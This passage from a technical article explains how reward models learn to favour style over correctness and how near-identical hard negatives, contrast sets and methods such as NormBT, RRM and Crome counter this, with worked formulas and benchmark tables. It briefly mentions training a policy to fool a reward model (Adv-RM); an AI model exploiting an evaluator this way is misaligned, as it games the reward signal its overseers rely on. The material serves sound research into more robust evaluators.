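A single training step exaggerates the problem. Content alone ranks every pair in this example correctly, so the influence of style fades with further training. With the original 80 and 20 pairs, the plainer correct answer already wins after four steps. The style weight then levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, while the content weight keeps growing.

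But content's weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it would take more than a thousand steps for a correct answer that is ten style units plainer to win. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes the same effect in linear classifiers. If training stops after a finite time, the classifier still relies on a misleading feature that the ideal solution would ignore. The ratio of that feature's weight to the useful feature's weight can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t after t steps.

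The more serious problem is that a real reward model often fails to detect the difference in content. If it misses the error in some of the ordinary pairs, those pairs differ in its features by (0, 1) or (0, −1), and no weight on content can rank them. Style still favours the better response in 80% of them, so the loss is lowest when σ(style weight) = 0.8, which gives a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39. Longer training now moves the style weight towards this value.

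Relying on style is then the model's best strategy on its training data, but it fails on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

If a model's features miss the error in a near-identical pair, the two responses have a feature difference of (0, 0), and a linear model learns nothing from them. A neural network can do better because training also changes its features. Style can't lower the loss on such a pair, so training pushes the network to develop a feature that detects the error. This doesn't guarantee the right feature, because the network could also memorise the pair or learn to recognise traces that editing left in the rejected response.

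### Contrast sets and counterfactual data

The idea of learning from small differences is much older than reward models. Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in one sound and have different meanings, which shows that the sound matters in that language. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) turned the idea into a general method for testing language models. Experts make small edits to a test example, usually ones that change the correct label. The edited versions form a contrast set, and the model passes only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

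Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets by editing test examples. A good model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, and from 93.8 to 84.2 on film reviews. On four of the datasets, the researchers also tested themselves on examples their colleagues had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits made some examples a little harder, but not enough to explain the larger drops in the models' scores.

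In the best-known training experiment, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, 2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, without unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. The workers left such words alone, so in the combined data each word appears under both labels and no longer predicts either. This is the same cancellation as in the formula for a single pair, but across the whole dataset.

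The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a small pretrained language model, in per cent:

| Training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| 1,700 rewrites alone | 80.4 | 90.8 | not reported |
| 19,000 originals | 93.2 | 88.3 | not reported |

BERT classified rewritten reviews less accurately after training on 19,000 original reviews than after training on 3,400 reviews, half of which were rewrites. The gap was wider for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When workers had rewritten the first sentence, BERT was right 54.3% of the time after training on 500,000 ordinary examples and 64.6% of the time after training on 8,300 examples that included rewrites.

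The same group of workers wrote the training and test rewrites, which favours models trained on the rewrites. The paired data still led by five points on the Amazon reviews, which are a fairer test. It beat the same amount of original data in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and three outside sources of text.

Training on rewrites alone worked much less well on the originals, so the benefit comes from having both versions. A preference pair always contains both, so it suits this kind of data. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel also use minimally different examples with different labels as a training signal in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*. They argue that more data from the same distribution can't stop a model from relying on spurious correlations.

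Smaller edits are not always better, though. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits tend to be simplistic. They had a language model make looser rewrites that reversed the sentiment but varied more in wording. In some settings, training on these rewrites gave better sentiment classifiers than training on hand-written minimal edits. Similarly, a reward model trained only on one-word substitutions could learn to spot swapped words but remain poor at spotting flawed arguments.

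### Near-identical texts have near-identical representations

The linear argument treats the features as fixed and counts an error as a full unit of content. In a neural reward model, the features are the network's internal representation of the response, and changing one word may hardly move it. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse what this does to training. For the final layer, which converts the representation h into a score, the size of the update from one pair is exactly

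(1 − σ(margin)) · ‖ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ‖

The double bars denote the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit that also grows with this distance, assuming the network is sufficiently smooth.

A near-identical pair that the model can't rank therefore has a large first factor but a small second one. From the values given earlier, an ordinary pair at a margin of 3 causes a larger update than a near-identical pair at a margin of 0.01 if the ordinary pair's representations are more than about 10.5 times as far apart as the near-identical pair's. Near-identical pairs direct the update to the right feature, but the update can be very small.

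Xie and colleagues found this effect on RewardBench. Among pairs with about the same margin, those with more distant representations produced larger updates. Pairs in the Reasoning section, which includes the programs that differ by a single bug, had the closest representations and produced the smallest updates.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by the average distance between paired representations in recent training data, divided by the distance for that pair. A pair half the average distance apart therefore counts double. They trained two small base models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Accuracy on Reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points across the four combinations, while accuracy on Chat Hard changed by less than a point.

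The improvement on RM-Bench was smaller. One reward model's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.7% on normal pairs and from 29.5% to 32.5% on hard ones. The hard-pair score is far below chance, so style still outweighs correctness. NormBT changes how much each pair counts, but it can't supply pairs in which style is uninformative. It also gives extra weight to near-identical pairs with a wrong label or a trivial difference, which makes careful labelling more important.

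### Why negatives alone do not teach invariance

Near-identical pairs teach a reward model to be sensitive to small differences between responses, but not to ignore style, because any style weight fits a pair with identical style equally well. In the toy example, the near-identical pairs halved the style weight only because they replaced half the ordinary pairs. To lower the style weight directly, a dataset needs pairs in which the better response is plainer, or pairs of equally good responses in different styles.

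Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) measured these two ingredients separately in an experiment in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They trained embedding models, which turn a text into a point in space, rather than reward models. Off-the-shelf embeddings place texts with similar wording close together, even if the texts contradict each other. Blair and colleagues wanted texts to be close when the same person would agree with both.

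Each training example is a triplet of an opinion (the anchor), a text that agrees with it (the positive) and a text that disagrees (the negative). The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with similarity to the anchor in place of the reward. A hard negative keeps most of the anchor's wording but reverses its position. A hard positive keeps the position but changes the wording. Easy positives share the anchor's wording and easy negatives don't, so a model can tell them apart by wording alone.

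GPT-4o wrote all four kinds of rewrite for the same 2,000 anchors, and each training run used 750 triplets. Blair and colleagues then tested the embeddings on new hard triplets and on votes and ratings from 11 online deliberation datasets, where the task was to predict which of two statements a participant had preferred. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Positive | Negative | Hard triplets | Participants' preferences |
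|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| Easy | Hard | 78.9 | 66.8 |
| Hard | Easy | 74.1 | 66.0 |
| Easy | Easy | 71.1 | 64.3 |
| No further training | | 48.3 | 65.2 |

On the hard triplets, most of the gain comes from hard negatives, and adding hard positives gains only one more point. Hard positives help more on participants' preferences, where they add 1.7 points, not much less than the 2.5 points gained by adding hard negatives to easy triplets. Participants' preferences are also the fairer test, because the same rewriting instructions produced both the hard training triplets and the hard test triplets.

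Training on easy triplets raised accuracy on the hard test from 48.3% to 71.1%, so most of the improvement on that test came from training on agreement at all. However, the model trained on easy triplets predicted participants' preferences slightly worse than the untrained model did. Only the versions with a hard side improved those predictions.

Blair and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such training reduces reliance on wording. If wording favours the wrong text on average, even with the positions of all three texts held fixed, then giving wording less weight than the original embedding does lowers the expected loss. The condition can hold when wording favours neither text for some triplets, but not when this is true of all of them. The theorem therefore does not cover a reward model trained only on near-identical pairs with identical style, since the loss is the same for every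 style weight.

Training on pairs where style always favours the wrong response risks teaching a reward model to penalise style. Blair and colleagues stopped after 46 training steps because they expected longer training to give wording a negative weight. The last row of the toy table shows the same effect. Like the Tülu model that favours plain answers, a reward model trained this way could do well on RM-Bench's hard pairs and badly on its easy ones.

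### Whether hard examples can lower robustness

A recent theorem appears to contradict the case for hard negatives. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers trained on images altered to mislead them. They prove that, in a simplified model of this training, adding hard examples lowers accuracy under attack. When they removed the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.2% to 84.7%.

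But "hard" means something different in this theorem. Lee and colleagues assume that a hard example has no robust feature, meaning one that still predicts the label when someone attacks the image. It has only fragile features and a "memorisation feature", which helps with that example in training but fails on new examples under attack. Their experiments partly support this assumption. A classifier trained without the 5,000 hardest images got almost none of them right under attack, while one trained with them got up to 100% right.

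A correctly labelled near-identical pair generally doesn't fit this definition. Its responses differ in something that determines quality, such as a reversed comparison or a wrong unit, and the same kind of error will occur in new responses. The pair is hard because the model can learn to detect the error but hasn't yet done so.

The theorem's mechanism doesn't carry over to linear reward models either. In Lee and colleagues' formulas, extra hard examples shift weight from the robust feature to the memorisation feature. Normal examples have a memorisation feature of zero, so the shift shrinks their weighted feature without changing its sign. This can change the classifier's answer only if there is a bias, a constant added to every score, which becomes larger relative to the weighted feature. With no bias, accuracy stays the same however many hard examples there are, and a reward model's margin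 has no bias because any such constant cancels out.

The CIFAR-10 result doesn't depend on the theorem, and some hard negatives match its description. If the label is wrong, or the answer depends on an obscure fact the model can't infer, memorising the pair may be the only way to lower the loss. A developer can check for this by holding out some hard pairs and training two reward models, one with the remaining hard pairs and one without. If both rank the held-out pairs equally badly, the first has probably memorised its hard pairs without learning anything general.

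Even for image classifiers, deleting every hard example would go too far. When Lee and colleagues removed more than about the hardest fifth of the images, accuracy under attack began to fall again. They prefer to soften the labels in proportion to difficulty, which trains the classifier to be less confident on harder images. It isn't clear that this would help reward models. When Xie and colleagues softened all the labels equally, accuracy on Reasoning fell by 3.1 points with one base model and rose by 0.8 points with the other.

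## How to build and check near-identical hard negatives

A near-identical pair teaches the right lesson only if its label is correct and nothing except the intended error separates the two responses. Developers can build such pairs in five steps:

1. Choose good responses to start from.
2. Make one change that turns a good response into a bad one.
3. Verify the label by checking both that the original is right and that the changed version is wrong.
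4. Remove anything else that gives the changed version away.
5. Decide how many of these pairs to mix with other training data.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a user asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. The answer is 180 / 2.5 = 72 km/h. One good response can supply three kinds of pair:

| Pair | First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
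| One wrong number | Average speed is distance divided by time, which gives 72 km/h. | Average speed is distance divided by time, which gives 75 km/h. | First is better |
| Wrong answer better presented | The same plain sentence with 72 km/h | A heading, the formula on its own line, a list of steps and "75 km/h" in bold | First is better |
| Paraphrase | The same plain sentence with 72 km/h | The train averages 72 km/h, since speed is distance over time. | Tie |

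The first pair trains sensitivity, because style can't help an evaluator rank it. The second discourages the shortcut of preferring elaborate answers, but it needs a counterpart in which the elaborate answer is right. The third trains invariance. The Bradley-Terry loss has no label for a tie, but a developer can enter the pair twice, once with each response marked as preferred. The combined loss is then lowest when the two responses score equally.

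The wrong number should also resemble a real mistake. Nobody is likely to get 75 km/h by accident, but someone who reads 2.5 hours as 2 hours 5 minutes gets 86.4. If a response states the speed twice, both copies have to change, or an evaluator can notice the contradiction without doing the division.

### Choosing good responses

The response chosen for editing should have no faults of its own, because if it is already wrong, adding another error gives little reason to prefer the original. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore made its smallest edits only to responses that LLM judges had scored highly.

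Both responses in a pair should also come from the same writer, preferably the policy that the evaluator will later score. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on image captions, with human captions as the chosen responses and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The reward model scored 36% on a public benchmark, well below chance. The two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, so it could tell them apart without detecting any errors. RewardBench's maths pairs have the same flaw.

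### Four ways to make the change

| Method | Cost | Realism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by rule | Almost nothing | Low, since it covers only errors that someone wrote a rule for | The edit may not make the response wrong |
| Ask a model to insert one error | A model call and a check per pair | Medium | The error may be harmless, or come with other changes |
| Sample wrong answers from the same model | Several samples per question, plus a verifier | High | The two responses may differ throughout |
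| Lead a strong model to answer badly | A few model calls per pair | Medium | The pairs may teach relevance but not accuracy |

#### Editing by rule

Li and colleagues' main experiment used rules to create the rejected captions. In one example, a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence is changed to make the fence blue. The rejected caption keeps the original's author, length and style, and only a fact about the image changes. Their program swaps words that describe colour, number, size or position, and made 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one CPU core. Some other rules shuffle a caption's sentences or attach the end of another caption.

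Li and colleagues trained only a small linear layer on top of an existing vision-language model. The layer was 3 to 5 points more accurate when trained on their edited captions than on a curated set of model-labelled preferences, with 15,000 pairs in each set. The advantage disappeared when they trained the whole language model on the curated pairs, which then matched or beat the edited captions, depending on the benchmark.

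Making more edits per caption didn't clearly improve benchmark accuracy. Accuracy on held-out training pairs was 82% with one phrase changed, 97.3% with three, and 99.6% with all editable phrases changed (13.6 on average), but overall accuracy on two public benchmarks moved by less than a point. On the 181 general questions in one of the benchmarks, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 54.7%. Each setting was trained only once, and 181 questions is a small sample.

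#### Asking a model to insert an error

A language model can insert errors that simple rules can't produce, such as a reversed cause or a misread condition, but it can also fail at this. When GPT-4o inserted the errors for RM-Bench's chat section, barely a third of the questions remained after human checks.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on training reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked strong models for subtly wrong answers without success, but they don't explain what went wrong. One difference from RM-Bench is that they asked for a wrong answer to the prompt, whereas in RM-Bench GPT-4o edited an existing right answer. Editing leaves a small change that a checker can find and confirm, while a wrong answer written from scratch may differ from the right one in many ways.

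#### Sampling wrong answers

The most realistic errors are those that the policy makes by itself. As with RM-Bench's maths and code pairs, a developer samples several answers to each question and uses a verifier to sort them into right and wrong. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that n independent samples include at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

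With eight samples, that chance is 57% at p = 0.9 but only 8% at p = 0.99, so easy questions yield few pairs.

Two independent solutions to the same problem may share little text. To get a near-identical pair, a developer can pair the right and wrong answers that overlap most, or correct the mistake in a wrong answer and use the corrected version as the chosen response.

Li and colleagues' results support using the policy's own errors as hard negatives. They sampled captions and answers from their policies, labelled them automatically and trained a reward model on 3,462 pairs. Using it to pick the best of 16 captions lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points, compared with the policy's default output. Reward models trained on edited captions brought no such improvement. Yet the new reward model scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a general benchmark, while the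 two trained on edited captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. The caption result is also weakened because the same object-matching measure supplied both the caption labels and the final scores.

Wrong samples can be as short as a final answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use them to label individual steps when training a process reward model. The usual approach, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Their method needs no such completions. It measures how much a step changes the probability that the model assigns to each answer:

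step reward = change in log p(right answer) − average change in log p(wrong answer)

The average covers four wrong answers sampled from the model. When the model keeps answering correctly, a program creates wrong answers by changing an operator or a sign.

In the train problem, suppose a step raises the probability of 72 from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers that of 86.4 from 0.2 to 0.05. If 86.4 is the only wrong answer considered, the reward is ln 2 + ln 4, or about 2.08. A step that only announces an answer in km/h might raise both probabilities by the same factor, and its reward would then be zero. The subtraction cancels any effect that is the same for right and wrong answers, much as shared features cancel in a near-identical pair.

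Labelling this way took 84% less time than Monte Carlo estimation with eight completions and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting model also scored higher on PRMBench, a benchmark for process reward models (58.8 against 38.8).

#### Leading a strong model to answer badly

Wang, Lee and colleagues had more success with a method inspired by *OffsetBias* (Park and colleagues, 2024). DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the prompt to be slightly off topic, and the stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 answers the rewritten version. That answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt, and DeepSeek-V3's answer to the original becomes the chosen one. As in LLMBar's largest adversarial group, polish is misleading because the stronger model writes the bad response.

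For the train problem, the rewritten prompt might ask how far the train travels in four hours. The strong model's answer, 288 km, would be well written and correctly calculated, but it wouldn't answer the original question.

Good reward models already catch nearly all off-topic answers like this one, so more such pairs would probably do little to help them detect wrong numbers. Wang, Lee and colleagues report that their largest reward model scored 95.2% on RewardBench, but they do not compare it with a model trained without the generated pairs. RewardBench also includes LLMBar pairs, so some of that score may reflect training on similar pairs.

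Developers can also create negatives by truncating good solutions, as was done for Master-RM, or by training a policy to fool the reward model, as in Adv-RM.

### Combining three sources in Plan-RewardBench

Wang, Hu and colleagues combined several of these methods in Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs for evaluators of AI agents. Each response is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the tools' replies. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests and what an agent does when no available tool can help.

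About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models. Another 22% come from perturbations and 8% from rule-based injections, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call unchanged. These percentages seem to cover both chosen and rejected trajectories. If all the perturbed and injected trajectories are rejected ones, they make up about 60% of the rejected trajectories.

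For the smallest edits, a model changes one thing in a high-scoring trajectory. It must change only what the agent tells the user, not the tool calls or the tools' replies. The researchers discard an edit if it changes the user's request, contradicts a tool's reply in a way they didn't intend, or makes the length or formatting stand out.

Three LLM judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median counts. A second review handles large disagreements and ties, and the researchers drop cases that remain unclear. After pairing the trajectories, they have a judge compare the two directly and keep the pair only if it confirms the label. With S tasks, N candidates per task, J judges, P pairs per task and K judges for the final check, this takes about

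S · N · J + S · P · K

calls to a judge. For 1,000 tasks with ten candidates, three judges and two pairs that one judge checks, that is 32,000 calls, nearly all of them for scoring candidates. Starting from fewer candidates therefore saves more than skipping the final check.

The finished pairs are hard. The table gives accuracies in per cent for four of the evaluators:

| Evaluator | Hardest planning tasks | Error recovery | Refusals | Average of seven parts |
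|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 65.1 | 53.9 | 65.9 |

No evaluator averaged higher than Qwen-Plus. The Skywork model is strong on RM-Bench, so doing well on short answers doesn't carry over to agent trajectories. Qwen-Plus and GPT-5 also helped generate the trajectories, which may have raised or lowered their scores.

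Length may reveal which example is the chosen one in the refusal pairs. Rejected examples average 2,233 tokens and chosen ones 1,219, while in the other six parts the two averages differ by at most about 5%. An evaluator that simply favours the shorter example might therefore do well on the refusal pairs, although with only 51 pairs, a few long trajectories could account for the gap.

Benchmark scores matched usefulness in a small test where five evaluators each tried to pick the best of four attempts at function-calling tasks. Random choice scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus 55.1 and a perfect chooser 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice. The weakest evaluator, which averaged 50.7% on the benchmark, did no better than random choice.

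### Verifying the label

The best verifier doesn't share the evaluator's weaknesses. For the train problem, a program can redo the division. For code, it can run tests, and for an agent, it can compare the answer with what the tools returned. Where no program can decide, people should judge the two responses in random order, without knowing which one was edited.

An LLM judge used to check pairs will reject the ones it can't judge correctly, and those may be the most useful. Plan-RewardBench has this limitation because it keeps a pair only if the final judge's verdict matches the label. Having a person review disputed pairs costs more than dropping them but keeps the hard cases.

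Wang, Hu and colleagues also had two people independently judge 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa for their agreement ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. This shows that people could judge the pairs consistently, which is necessary for good labels, but not how often their verdicts matched the benchmark's own labels, which a developer needs to know.

An imperfect check can still remove most of the bad pairs. Suppose 20% of edits fail to make the response wrong, and a checker catches 90% of these while wrongly discarding 5% of the good pairs. Of every 100 pairs, 2 bad ones and 76 good ones remain, so the share of bad pairs falls from 20% to 2.6%.

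### What wrong labels cost

Even a few per cent of wrong labels matters, because a pair counts for more in training the more strongly its label contradicts the reward model's ranking. If the better response has a margin of 3, a correctly labelled pair has a weight, 1 − σ(margin), of 0.047. Reversing the label changes the margin to −3 and the weight to 0.953, twenty times as much. If 5% of the labels are wrong, their total weight is 0.05 × 0.953 = 0.048, against 0.95 × 0.047 = 0.045 for the correct ones, so training pushes the margin back down.

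The two sides balance when σ(margin) equals the share of correct labels. If e is the share of wrong labels, this happens at

margin = ln( (1 − e) / e )

| Wrong labels | Margin at which training settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 |
| 5% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0 |

This calculation assumes that the errors are random and that the model can't memorise which pairs are mislabelled. Under those assumptions, wrong labels shrink the margin but don't reverse the ranking until they make up half of the data. Li and colleagues derive the same formula for edited captions when some of the original captions are wrong.

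Label errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. A rule that changes units might turn 72 km/h into 20 m/s, which is the same speed. If every such edit is labelled as an error, all labels of that type are wrong, and the model learns to penalise correct answers. The overall error rate could still be below 1%, so developers should estimate the rate separately for each type of edit. If a random sample of 59 pairs of one type contains no wrong labels, the true error rate for that type is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence requires 299 pairs with no wrong labels.

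### Finding giveaways

Even a correctly labeled pair is a poor test if the evaluator can pick out the bad response without detecting its error. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran several checks for this problem in *Personalized RewardBench*. For each of the benchmark's 2,830 questions, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that meets a particular user's needs and another that deliberately doesn't.

#### Human ratings of everything else

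Five annotators rated every response from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance, helpfulness and how well it met the user's needs. Gemini rewrote responses that they criticised, for 156 questions in the first round and 26 in the second.

In the paper's ratings, rejected responses score 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on the three general qualities, although the paper states that the final responses differ only in how well they suit the user. The gap in meeting the user's needs is far larger, about 3.4 points, so the main contrast is the intended one. Still, an evaluator that knows nothing about the user could get some pairs right by choosing the generally better answer.

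#### A classifier that sees one response

The next check is to train a simple classifier to predict whether a response is the chosen one, without giving it the prompt or the other response. If nothing in the response itself indicates whether it was chosen, the classifier should be right about half the time. Ma and colleagues trained one classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another on five measures of style, including length and punctuation. These classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time.

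Ma and colleagues take the classifier's 65% accuracy on single responses as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is clearly above chance, and comparing two responses makes the signal stronger. If the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the two scores in a pair are independent, 65% on single responses corresponds to about 71% on pairs. Most reward models in the paper scored between 60% and 72%, so a judge that used only style could roughly match them if it had learned this benchmark's stylistic patterns. Public reward models haven't trained on the benchmark's labels, so they may not use these cues, but a model trained on pairs made the same way probably would.

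The classifier should use only style features, because a stronger model might detect a false statement from the response alone, and that isn't a stylistic giveaway. Both responses in a pair should go in the training set or both in the test set. If they are separated, the classifier tends to give the test response the same label as its near-identical partner in the training set, which is the wrong label. This pushes accuracy below 50% and can hide a real giveaway.

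#### Edits in both directions

If the edited response is always the wrong one, a model can learn to detect editing instead of errors. To prevent this, a developer can create half the pairs by correcting a wrong answer, so that the edited response is the better one. Kaushik and colleagues similarly had workers edit film reviews in both directions, from positive to negative and from negative to positive.

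Sometimes the developer can change the prompt instead of the responses. In the first pair of the worked example, if the prompt says the train covers 187.5 km in 2.5 hours, its average speed is 75 km/h, and the two responses swap labels without any change to their text. Each response is then right under one prompt and wrong under the other, so a classifier that sees only one response and no prompt can't exceed 50% accuracy. The evaluator has to use the prompt to do better.

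#### Overlap and length

Overlap statistics show whether the responses are as similar as intended. ROUGE-1 measures the share of words that two texts have in common. The sentences with 72 and 75 km/h share ten of their eleven words, which gives a score of 0.91. Ma and colleagues' pairs average about 0.40, so the responses in a pair are similar in topic but not near-identical.

They also measured the responses' overlap with the written list of the user's needs. It was 0.30 to 0.34 for chosen responses and 0.18 to 0.21 for rejected ones, so the responses differ in how they address those needs, as intended. But an evaluator given the list could choose correctly just by counting shared words.

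Length needs a separate check, even when most pairs match on it. In Li and colleagues' data, about two thirds of the rejected captions were as long as the chosen ones, and most of the others were shorter. Reward models built on two sizes of Qwen3-VL learned opposite length preferences from these data. On a part of the benchmark where length predicts the label, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. Pairs of equal length don't teach a model which length to prefer, so a small imbalance in the remaining pairs, or a tendency of the base model, can determine its preference.

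#### Paraphrase tests

The last check is to paraphrase both responses and see whether evaluators still rank them the same way. Ma and colleagues did this with six reward models, whose accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that the models weren't relying on Gemini's exact wording, though length and structure can survive a paraphrase. The result is also somewhat uncertain, because the accuracies before paraphrasing differ from the paper's main results by up to 6.5 points for the same models.

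A model that paraphrases a near-identical pair may correct the error or introduce another one, so the label of the rewritten pair has to be verified again.

### Setting the mix

There is little evidence on what share of the training pairs should be hard negatives. Plan-RewardBench's three shares were a design choice, made because the researchers wanted mostly realistic failures and worried that forcing a balance between categories would produce artificial-looking negatives. Wang, Lee and colleagues used 82,000 pairs, including about 46,000 from two public datasets, which leaves about 36,000 (44%) generated pairs. They don't report trying other proportions.

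The closest test is by Li and colleagues, who compared a reward model trained only on one-phrase substitutions with one trained on their standard set of 15,000 pairs. In the standard set, 65% of the negatives are word substitutions, 17% are captions with another caption's ending, 10% are shuffled captions and 8% are captions of other images. The first model scored higher on VL-RewardBench (70.9% against 67.9%) but lower on another benchmark (67.3% against 68.2%). The narrower set also left out captions of other images and edits that changed length, so the experiment can't show which difference affected the scores.

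They also trained reward models on edited captions first and then on the policy's own errors. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, this scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for the edits alone and 61.6% for the policy's errors alone. The one-point lead over the edits alone could be chance, but the 7.4-point lead over the policy's errors alone is too large for that. Easily made edits may therefore be a good first stage when the policy's own errors are scarce.

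A developer can find a suitable share of near-identical pairs by training several reward models on the same total number of pairs, with 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% of them near-identical. Keeping the total fixed separates the effect of the mix from the effect of more data. The test set should include near-identical pairs built by a different method from the training pairs, pairs in which the wrong answer is better presented, ordinary pairs and ties. If accuracy on ordinary pairs falls or the scores of tied responses move further apart as the share rises, the extra hard negatives are hurting the model more than helping it. Each setting needs several training runs, since the differences may be only a point or two.

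## Training methods that separate content from style

Near-identical pairs usually make up only part of a training set, and style still predicts the label in the rest. Researchers have therefore tried to train on ordinary preference pairs without teaching the evaluator to reward style. RRM pairs existing responses with other prompts, Crome adds rewritten responses, and DynaCF gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks by style. RightDiff trains an LLM judge to list the differences between two responses before choosing one. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase-regularised loss has a similar aim, but it only encourages similar scores for a response and its paraphrase.

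### RRM: responses under the wrong prompt

Both responses in an ordinary pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without reading the prompt at all. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, weaken such shortcuts by also showing the model responses written for other prompts:

1. Match each training example with two others at random. Its prompt now has two responses of its own and four foreign ones.
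2. Pair each of its own responses with each foreign one and label its own as the winner, which gives eight new pairs.
3. Pair the foreign responses with one another and label them ties, which gives six more.
4. Train an ordinary reward model on the original data, use it to score a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.
5. Train the final model on the original pairs and the new ones that remain.

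A response taken from another prompt keeps its length and formatting but now loses to responses written for the current prompt. Suppose 10% of chosen responses, and no rejected ones, open with the same phrase. In the original data, the phrase appears only in winning responses. In the eight new pairs with a winner, it is equally common in winners and losers. Counting the original pair too, only five of its nine appearances are in winners, before any filtering. Some ties pair another prompt's chosen response with its rejected one, so a preference that ignores the prompt directly raises the loss.

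Liu, Xiong and colleagues added a fixed opening phrase to 10% of the chosen responses in their training data, then to some of the candidates in best-of-8 and best-of-64 selection. Their robust reward model (RRM) picked answers with the phrase less often than the standard reward model did.

Their main experiment started from 700,000 preference pairs and grew to 2.4 million, so the filter kept about 35% of the new pairs it scored. The base model was Gemma-2-9b-it, trained to read both responses together and predict the winner. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent:

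| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The improvement on Chat Hard makes sense because that section includes the LLMBar pairs, whose rejected responses answer a different request. RRM's new pairs train the model to reject such responses, but not to find a wrong step in an otherwise relevant solution, and the error rate on Reasoning rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that style matters less in maths and code, where developers can use known answers as the reward instead.

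An independent replication supports only part of this result. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* used RRM as a baseline on another dataset, with three base models and two types of reward model. Chat Hard scores rose by 7.4 to 13.4 points in all six combinations. But in the closest match to the original experiment, Safety fell by 2.8 points and Reasoning rose by 1.4, the reverse of what the first team found.

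RRM labels a response written for another prompt as worse than the prompt's own rejected response. This rule could hurt safety when the prompt is harmful, because a refusal written for another harmful prompt may be a good answer, while the prompt's own rejected response may comply with the request.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates a policy on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning loop. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3% while the answers became 29% shorter, so the policy mainly improved by winning about as often with much less text. The ties in RRM's training data contributed little here, since removing them lowered the adjusted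 win rate by less than a point and slightly raised the overall score on MT-Bench.

### Crome: changing one quality at a time

RRM's new pairs differ in topic, which is a far bigger difference than one wrong number. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that differ mainly in one quality:

1. Ask a language model which qualities matter for an answer to the prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness.
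2. Have it rewrite the rejected response to improve one of these qualities, or the chosen response to worsen one, with as few other changes as possible.
3. Pair each rewrite with the response it came from, and label the better version as chosen once a check has confirmed the change.
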